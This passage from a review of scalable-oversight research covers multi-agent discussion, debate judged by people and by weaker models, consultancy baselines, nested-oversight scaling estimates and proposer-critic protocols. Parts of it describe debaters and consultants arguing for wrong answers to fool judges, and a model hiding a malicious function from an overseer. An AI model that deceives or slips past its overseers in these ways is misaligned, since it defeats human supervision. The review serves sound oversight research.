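| One Llama, two Mistral | 40.0 | 28.0 |

Across MMLU, GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, discussion lowered the group's accuracy in 21 of 30 cases, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of the changes are small, and some are probably noise, since the standard errors are around two points. The results are clearer for groups of one GPT-4o-mini and two weaker agents. Every such group scored lower than GPT-4o-mini alone, on all three benchmarks.

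Agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers to correct ones. This may be partly because an agent that is usually right starts with more correct answers than wrong ones. The changes therefore show that discussion hurt the group, but not that agents generally prefer wrong answers.

Agents were more likely to abandon a right answer the fewer other agents shared it. Agents that kept their right answers in the first round often gave them up in the second, when the others still disagreed. Following a majority is sensible if the majority is usually right, but these agents also followed majorities of weaker models. Wynn and colleagues told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This did not significantly reduce flips from right to wrong answers, and in many cases there were more of them.

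In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed discussions by hand. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's false assumptions. In 17, the right answer came up, but the final selection missed it. In the remaining 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to the others, or the discussion became repetitive or lost its format. Giving in therefore explains at most 18 of these failures, fewer than the work on flips might suggest. The 65 cases do not show how much damage the discussion did, because if all the agents were wrong from the start, a plain vote would have failed too.

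Discussion can lower accuracy even when no agent is weaker than the others. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave models of up to 14 billion parameters the reference answer and had them mark solutions as correct or incorrect. Three agents gave verdicts, criticised one another's and revised their own for up to five rounds. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, which was 3.3 points less than its strongest member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B also scored 0.8 points less than a single copy, and three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 0.7 points less. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a one-word verdict gives agents little to examine, so an agent that had been right can switch to another's confident but wrong verdict.

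Voting hardly helped on this task either. The best panel of three judges scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. The large gains from voting in the arithmetic experiment depended on mistakes that differed from agent to agent.

### When discussion beats a vote

The most systematic case for discussion comes from Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*. They start from the questions on which at least one agent's first answer is right but the vote is wrong, and call the share of such questions the *recoverable headroom*. The effect of discussion compared with a vote on the first answers is then

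gain = headroom × recovery rate + share with no right answer × discovery rate − share the vote gets right × damage rate

Suppose that before discussion, the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions. On 14 others, only a minority of agents has the right answer, and on the last 16 no agent has it. If discussion corrects the vote on 6 of the 14 and 1 of the 16 but makes it wrong on 4 of the 70, the net gain is 3 questions. If no minority had held a right answer, the 6 corrections would be missing and the same discussion would produce a net loss of 3.

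Zhao and colleagues then add arguments to the counting model. Each agent that gives an answer still adds one count to it, and the arguments for that answer can add more. In the example with expected counts of (6, 4), suppose the arguments are worth ten more votes. If seven of the ten go to the right answer, the counts become (13, 7) and belief in it rises from 0.60 to 0.65. If six do, belief stays at 0.60, and if five do, it falls to 0.55. Arguments raise belief in the right answer only when they favour it more strongly than the agents' existing beliefs and votes do. If the agents had no earlier preference and vote three to one, the arguments for the minority answer must outweigh those for the majority answer by more than two votes to overturn the result.

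To test whether real agents respond to arguments in this way, Zhao and colleagues chose questions on which the first answers included a right and a wrong one, and varied only what an agent read from its peers. They took correct and incorrect explanations of equal length and removed every mention of the answer. Agents leaned more towards the right answer after reading the correct explanation than after the incorrect one, with both models and on both datasets tested. The agents could not count votes, so the content of the reasoning must have made the difference. In a related test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. This result is less informative about ordinary discussions, because nobody in them knows which answer to support.

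The same study compared discussion with voting, using a similar amount of computing for each. With Qwen3-4B, four agents that discussed for three rounds averaged 74.8%, against 71.6% for a vote among 20 independent answers. With OLMo-3-7B, the scores were 60.1% and 58.2%. Much of discussion's lead with Qwen came from 60 questions on morality, where discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, discussion did better than voting on science, computing and accounting but worse on both sets of mathematics problems.

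Newer models may be better at judging one another's arguments. Under the same protocol, the older Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from discussion while Qwen3-4B gained steadily, though the two models also differ in size. The main experiments of Choi and colleagues used models from the older generation. Discussion did not improve OLMo's results on mathematics, even though some agents had the right answer.

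### Diversity, confidence and training

If gains depend on at least one agent starting with the right answer, the agents should be good at different questions. Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of a model by adding random noise to its parameters, then selected four that together covered as many questions as possible. They tested selection using known answers and selection using only the agreement among the copies. Over five repetitions, the selected groups beat ordinary discussion by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average.

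Other kinds of diversity have been less useful. Wynn and colleagues found that groups of mixed ability often got worse, although they cite a theoretical result by Estornell and Liu that such a mix should improve discussion. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues found that groups of different models beat the best group of identical ones in only one of six comparisons, although they always beat the worst. A mixed group may therefore be reasonable when nobody knows which model is best. Choi and colleagues gave agents different roles instead. On the medical questions, a group with a doctor and a psychologist scored 84% after two rounds of discussion, compared with 82% with a plain vote. On GSM8K, a group with a mathematician and a lawyer scored 80% after discussion, compared with 94% with a vote.

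Another remedy is to give more weight to agents that are more likely to be right. The counting model shows why this could work. Suppose a strong agent has counts of (4, 1) and a weak one has (2, 3), so they are right 80% and 40% of the time. After each agent reads both answers, their expected accuracies are 74% and 46%. The weak agent gains as much as the strong one loses, so the average stays the same. If the strong agent starts with (40, 10), which represents the same belief held more firmly, it falls only to 79% while the weak agent still rises to 46%, and the average improves. If instead the weak agent holds its belief more firmly, with (20, 30), the strong agent still falls to 74% while the weak one barely improves, and the average gets worse.

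Confidence helps only if the more confident agents are also more accurate. Wynn and colleagues recommend confidence estimates as a possible remedy but did not test them. They also describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which a model judge often preferred a confident, emotional false answer to a calm true one, so how sure an agent sounds is a poor measure of how much weight its answer deserves.

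Choi and colleagues tried two rules that make agents less likely to abandon right answers. Under the first, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. Under the second, an agent adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. After two rounds, both rules raised Qwen's average from about 73% to 76%, just below the 76.9% from a plain vote. A third rule uses ground truth to lock in every right answer as soon as an agent gives it. This reached 83% after five rounds, but like the answer key that stops a revision loop, it requires someone who already knows the answer.

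Training could teach agents when to keep an answer and when to change it. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Estornell and colleagues and by Subramaniam and colleagues, who trained some agents to produce answers and others to criticise them. The trained groups of agents beat untrained ones on reasoning benchmarks. This fits with results from SCoRe, a training method that improved a single model's revisions mainly by making it less likely to change correct answers to wrong ones. Such training needs some signal of which answers are right. If that signal is the majority answer, training will also reinforce the agents' shared false beliefs.

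### When one participant is the weak supervisor

When a weak supervisor joins the discussion as another agent, its influence depends mostly on how many strong models are in the group. On MMLU, one Mistral agent made little difference alongside two GPT-4o-mini agents, and the group scored 81%, slightly less than one GPT-4o-mini alone. Two Mistral agents alongside one GPT-4o-mini brought the group's score down to 59%. Neither group benefited from checking by the weaker model, because it mainly contributed its own answer, which was usually wrong.

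The supervisor could instead let several copies of the strong model answer each question and choose among their answers. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, four Qwen3-4B agents chosen for their coverage answered 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU. At least one of their first answers was right on 84% of the questions, while a vote among them was right on 72%, so choosing the right answer whenever it was present would have scored 12 points higher than the vote.

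An imperfect supervisor could easily lower the score. Suppose that on 42 of 100 questions the agents disagree and at least one of them is right, and that the vote is right on 30 of the 42. A supervisor who picks the right answer 60% of the time would correct about 7 of the vote's 12 errors but overturn 12 of its 30 right answers. To do better than the vote, the supervisor has to be right on more than 71% of these 42 questions, or overrule the vote only where it has good reason to.

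The supervisor should also see the answers from before the discussion. In the same experiment, the vote's accuracy rose from 72% to 76% over five rounds, but the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84% to 76%. By the end, almost no agent had the right answer to a question that the vote got wrong, so a supervisor who read only the final answers could hardly have improved on the vote. Judged debate avoids this loss by making the debaters defend different answers until the judge decides.

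## Studies in which people judge debates

In the experiments so far, people read a short debate and pick the answer that seems right, whereas in theory a debate ends at a single point that the judge can check. Many of these studies use QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used, because someone who has read the story knows things that the judge does not.

### Arguments beside a visible story

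In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested one round of argument. Freelance writers read each story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story in that time.

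On about half of the questions, hurried readers had fallen for the wrong answer and careful readers had found it the most tempting one. Judges got 68.0% of these questions right with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the quotations, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments. So the quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them.

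The two writers in the earlier study had not answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also used only the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% with the arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments added as well. None of these differences was significant.

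These comparisons are demanding tests of whether arguments add anything to the evidence, because the judges who saw no arguments had the same quotations as the others. However, a judge who can spend five minutes with the story may not need much help from a debater.

### Hiding the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave the judge no access to the story at all:

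1. Two debaters read a science fiction story, and each has to defend one of two answers.
2. The judge sees only the question and the answers, and gives a probability for each.
3. The debaters write opening statements at the same time and then take turns. Each turn has at most 750 characters, of which 250 can be quotations. The software highlights these so that the judge knows they are genuine.
4. After each round, the judge updates the probabilities and either stops or accepts a small penalty to continue.

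Because the stories are fictional, judges could not know the answers from elsewhere, and nearly all started close to 50/50 between the two answers. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, standing in for skilled future models. In consultancy, a single consultant defended a randomly assigned answer and had twice as much space per turn as a debater.

Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 with debate and −1.24 with consultancy. A judge who said 50/50 and stopped immediately would have scored −1, which is better than the consultancy average.

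Michael and colleagues then read every session that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies. Many had more than one cause. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to the opening statements. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Michael and colleagues expect that with more skilled experts, honest debaters would leave out important evidence less often, but judges would find it harder to get evidence out of dishonest consultants. They acknowledge that skill would help dishonest debaters too.

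The experiment was not perfectly controlled. The consultancies began about four months after the debates, the group of debaters changed in the meantime, and 6 of the 19 participants were on the research team.

The advantage of debate also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. About a third of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one.

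### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from models by selecting their arguments. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each turn, and a second copy without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and consultants again had twice as many words as each debater. The human part of the main test used 21 judges and 47 questions.

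| Experts | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 60% for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is only approximate.

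Khan and colleagues also ranked 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision, by how often they won before a model judge. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it defended the right answer, so the judge was more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater faced each other. With consultants, the judge was less accurate when the consultant was more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest already argue well for right answers, so selecting for persuasion mostly improves their case for wrong ones. In a debate, an opponent can answer that improved case.

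The evidence from human judges is more limited. People were less accurate when judging debates by two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than debates by GPT-4-Turbo. But their accuracy was about the same for both weaker models, although the model judges had ranked these two far apart. People and models apparently find different things persuasive. Picking the best of 16 arguments is also weak optimization compared with training a model to win, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with models that try to deceive.

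### Evidence, arguments and extra rounds

When judges can't see the story, any protocol that shows them part of it should help. To separate the effect of the evidence from that of the arguments, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text made it easier to defend a wrong answer. They did not repeat this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations. These findings and those of Parrish and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of debate in these studies comes from showing the judge evidence.

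Having an opponent still seems to improve the evidence a judge sees. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more new text per round than a pair of debaters did, and over more rounds, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. A dishonest consultant can quote a great deal and leave out the one sentence that settles the question, whereas an opponent has a strong reason to quote it. The judge can then rely on that quotation without trusting either side.

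This only works if the judge knows the quotations are genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that otherwise a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They expect other fields to need their own kinds of verifiable evidence, such as experimental data in physics, and doubt a model could easily cite a source for everything it knows.

These studies provide little evidence that longer debates help. Counter-arguments made no difference in the study by Parrish and colleagues. In the study by Khan and colleagues, people who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as people who only read the transcript. The model judges did best after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly worse after that. Still, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues made some mistakes by stopping before the first rebuttal, which is a reason to require at least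 one reply. Neither hidden-story study assigned people to debates with different numbers of rounds.

### Claims people already have views about

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject people already have opinions about, unlike the plot of an obscure science fiction story. It used claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant, and judged it again. The models had reference sources to cite, and the participants could ask questions.

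Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views and sceptics both gained about seven points from debate. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 56.0% but raised that of the sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. For the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not significant. People with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates.

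A debate about COVID-19 can inform people as well as help them check claims, and Rahman and colleagues had no group that read only the sources. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, comes closer to testing argument alone. Its debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no hidden text and no verified quotations. They argued about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. For example, one debater claimed that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other claimed that it funded early research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

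Each participant judged only one debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise is statistically significant, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of the rise may just be unlucky guessers returning to average. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

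In another condition, participants read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the claim under debate. They may have learned something general about the topic, but the debaters also had instructions to argue in line with a broader position, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, which bears directly on the second claim. The estimate is also imprecise, with an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points in either direction.

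Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. In the study by Khan and colleagues, combining up to six people's verdicts by confidence raised accuracy with debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

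### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Assigned consultancy makes the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the adviser gets 50%. An assistant that chooses its own answers would usually do better than that. The results of Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Final accuracy after consultancy | Judge was right at first | Judge was wrong at first |
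|---|---|---|
| Consultant defends the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

Overall, judges answered correctly about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% of the time when the consultant didn't. If they had responded the same way to a consultant who was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would have been 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37%, or about 70%, the same as with debate. If the consultant had been right more often than that, judges would have been more accurate with consultancy than with debate.

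The same calculation works for the human experts in the study by Michael and colleagues. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultancies were dishonest, judges must have been right in about 88% of the honest ones to reach 74% overall. An adviser who was correct about 86% of the time would then have matched debate.

Michael and colleagues chose assigned consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned only to sound right. It is a reasonable baseline for that danger, but beating it doesn't show that debate is better than asking a model that is usually honest. That comparison requires an adviser that chooses its own answer, a setup that Elasky and colleagues trace to Fabien Roger's 2024 post "Open consultancy".

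Consultancy also differs from debate in that the judge hears only one side. Debate could help judges just by giving them a case for each answer, even if the debaters never reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) addresses this with "double consultancy", where the judge gets a separate case for each answer. None of the hidden-story studies with human judges included such a condition. The closest human evidence is from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges read two independent arguments and then the replies, and the replies did not help. So it is still unclear whether people benefit from the debaters' exchange or only from hearing both sides.

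### Critiques without an opponent

A model can also help a judge by criticising an answer without defending another one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by Saunders and colleagues (2022) studies this approach. Michael and colleagues list it alongside debate as a way to use a model's abilities to help the people who evaluate it. The critic may point out a fault the judge would have missed, but it may also invent one.

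Invented faults are especially harmful when most answers are right. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right, and the critic finds the fault in 8 of the 10 wrong ones but also invents faults in 18 of the right ones. A reviewer who believes every critique gives the correct verdict on 80 answers, while one who ignores the critic and accepts every answer gives the correct verdict on 90. To do better than that, a reviewer who accepts the 8 real findings has to reject at least 11 of the 18 invented faults. Khan and colleagues note that judging a critique can be difficult, and that a critique of the critique can then help. In a debate, the other debater has a reason to supply one.

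## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

Using a small model as the judge lets researchers vary the judge's ability and test debate on questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see. In those tests, the judge is weaker only because it knows less or reasons less well, and debate has to make up for that weakness to be useful in supervising very capable models.

### Nine tasks and four judges

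In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each and two possible answers per question. In three reading tasks, only the debaters saw the article. In five other text tasks, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. These covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, popular misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth task used questions about images. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated for three rounds, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

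Judges did better with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than when they answer alone.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
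| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

All four judges did best on the reading tasks when they could read the article. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges, debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro at most slightly. Kenton and colleagues consider these two the most informative judges for such tasks, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters.

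Judges often reached the wrong verdict because they reasoned poorly. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In 6 of the 12 about popular misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. Asking judges to reason step by step did not improve their accuracy and sometimes lowered it, perhaps because they relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments.

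More persuasive debaters made the judge slightly more accurate, mainly on the reading tasks. The effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found in experiments that hid the stories from the judge.

### When the strong model chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues also had the strong model argue for the answer it would have chosen itself. In *open consultancy* it has no opponent, while in *open debate* a second copy has to defend the other answer. The strong model chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

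In open consultancy, judges mostly accepted the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught far more of the strong model's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers. Overall accuracy was therefore no better with open debate, and it was lower on the reading tasks.

Open debate can still give a better training signal than open consultancy, even when the judge is less accurate. Suppose the strong model is right 84% of the time, and a judge in open consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then 77% with consultancy and 74% with debate. But 87.5% of the answers accepted in debate are right, while the answers accepted in consultancy are right 84% of the time, no more often than the model's unfiltered answers.

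### As the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the capabilities of both sides. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If an overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. It also had separate ratings for how well it played the overseer and the opponent in each of four games. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

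In the debate game, the overseer is a judge who reads three rounds of argument and wins by choosing the right answer. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets. On three of them, models with higher general ratings were better judges but were no harder to judge when they debated, presumably because extra skill helps the honest debater about as much as the dishonest one. On the fourth dataset, general ability made little difference to performance in either role.

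When one model hid a malicious function in a program and another had to find it, general ability helped the model hiding the function more than the one looking for it. This was because stronger models more often produced a hidden function that worked, not because they hid it better.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how likely *nested oversight* is to succeed, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the strongest model. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

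Adding intermediate models between the first overseer and the strongest model helps only if the game favours the overseer enough. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game for both sides. If the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, all three steps succeed 56% of the time. Without that advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time.

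Engels and colleagues used the ratings they had measured to estimate that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate across a 400-point gap, and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. These figures are not directly comparable, because a judge who guesses in debate is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The debate estimate is therefore barely above chance. It is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The calculation also assumes that the oversight steps are independent, although an error that one overseer misses could affect every later step.

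### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which nobody has to defend an answer they consider wrong:

1. A strong model, the *proposer*, solves a problem.
2. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it, giving reasons.
3. Both speak in two rounds, without seeing what the other says in the same round.
4. A weaker judge, who can see the problem, the solution and the exchange, decides whether the solution is correct.

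The proposer and the critic can both win, unlike the debaters in the original proposal by Irving and colleagues. The main baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

The problems were 976 programming tasks from competitions and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, a solver must infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests provided the ground truth for the programming tasks, and target grids provided it for the puzzles.

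Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could get a high accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × right approvals / (2 × right approvals + wrong approvals + wrong rejections)

The score for incorrect solutions uses right rejections in place of right approvals, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. For example, if 80 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, accuracy is 80%. F1 is 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is 0.44. A judge that approves 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 14 of the incorrect ones has an accuracy of 86% and a macro-F1 of 0.79.

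In the table, the critic's accuracy is how often it was right to agree or disagree. The accuracies are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report. The problem sets differ slightly between columns, so small differences in the results mean little.

| Strong model and judge | Critic (%) | Judge, solution only (%) | Judge, consultancy (%) | Judge, debate (%) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy (points) |
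|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 90.9 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 78.1 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 89.4 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 83.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.6 | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, with gains of about 7 to 16 points. The low end is from the larger Qwen pair, whose gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. For the last two pairs, the data can't rule out a gain of around three points.

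In the three pairs that gained from debate, the main change was that the judge approved fewer incorrect solutions. For the Gemini pair, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all cases with consultancy to 8.3% with debate, while wrong rejections hardly changed. This matters for training because a wrong approval rewards an incorrect solution.

### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the pairs that gained from those that did not. First, the critic has to classify solutions better than the judge does alone. In the table, the critic's accuracy is 11 to 15 points higher than the lone judge's for the three pairs that gained, 1.5 points higher for the smaller Qwen pair, and 3.5 points lower for gpt-oss.

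The generation-verification gap did not predict which pairs would gain. In all five pairs, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems and classified 80% of its solutions correctly. But the judge, gpt-oss-20B, classified 83% correctly on its own, although it solved only 59% of the problems. The gap compares a model's checking with its own solving, so it doesn't show whether the critic has information the judge lacks.

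Measuring the gap this way also makes a positive value easy to get. A model that approved all its own solutions would classify them exactly as accurately as it solved the problems, because it would be right whenever the solution was. Any real ability to check then makes the gap positive.

The other condition is that the judge checks what the critic claims. One programming task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes so that its subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program accepted some totals that are too small for any such tree. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the total for n nodes is at least 2n − 1. The judge rederived this bound, tried the case of three nodes and a total of 3, and correctly rejected the program.

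The gpt-oss judge often behaved differently. In one debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed on an input of zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program treated zero as a special case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review how judges reached their correct verdicts. Judges in the three successful pairs did their own checking in 78 to 100% of these cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of cases with consultancy but only 31% with debate, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% and 53%. No human checked how reliable Claude's labels were, but the drop for gpt-oss is large.

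It is less clear that checking matters separately. Both conditions held for three pairs and both failed for two, so we cannot tell from these pairs what happens when only one holds. A judge who adopted a better critic's verdicts without checking them would also improve. In the three successful pairs, the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdicts directly would have worked about as well. A separate judge matters more when the critic might be deceptive, but nobody instructed or trained these critics to deceive.

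Across the five pairs, the critics approved an incorrect solution in 7 to 20% of all cases. They objected to a correct one in at most 2% of cases on the puzzles, but in 3 to 11% on the programming problems. A critic can misdescribe a program's steps, and a judge who does not run the program may believe the critic.

### A stronger judge or a simpler prompt

Elasky and colleagues reran the verdicts for the larger Qwen pair with a stronger judge and a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt omitted the original's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently.

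| Judge and prompt | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The scores with debate barely change. The gain shrinks because the judge does better with consultancy, and the 1.9-point gain in the last row is not statistically significant. About half of the original 14 points therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse without a critic. The results are also encouraging for weak supervision, because the smaller judge did as well as the larger one when it had a critic.

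A simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all formats, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so it is unclear how much the gains in those experiments depend on the prompt's wording.

### One critique or several rounds

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For all three successful pairs, when the judge saw only the solution and this statement, its macro-F1 was statistically indistinguishable from its score after a full debate. The two sets of verdicts agreed in 94 to 99% of cases. For the smaller Qwen pair, the rebuttals changed 132 of 988 verdicts, mostly from rejection to approval, but did not improve macro-F1.

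A single critique is also cheaper than a full debate. For the Gemini pair, the critique and verdict cost about $0.13 per puzzle, compared with $0.49 for the debate, excluding the cost of producing the solution.

The critic's benefit did not come only from extra computation. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tested two consultants that each solved the problem independently and defended its own solution. Using two consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the smaller pair.

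Like Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found little value in extra rounds of debate, with no significant difference between one round and three. This does not contradict the theory, because none of these experiments required debaters to split a claim into ever smaller parts. We can also learn little from the programming tasks about obfuscated arguments, where nobody can find the error, because a single counterexample can show that a program is wrong.

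Debaters trained to win might make better use of later rounds. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates used to label answers and leave open whether rebuttals would help in training.

### When the answer key is wrong

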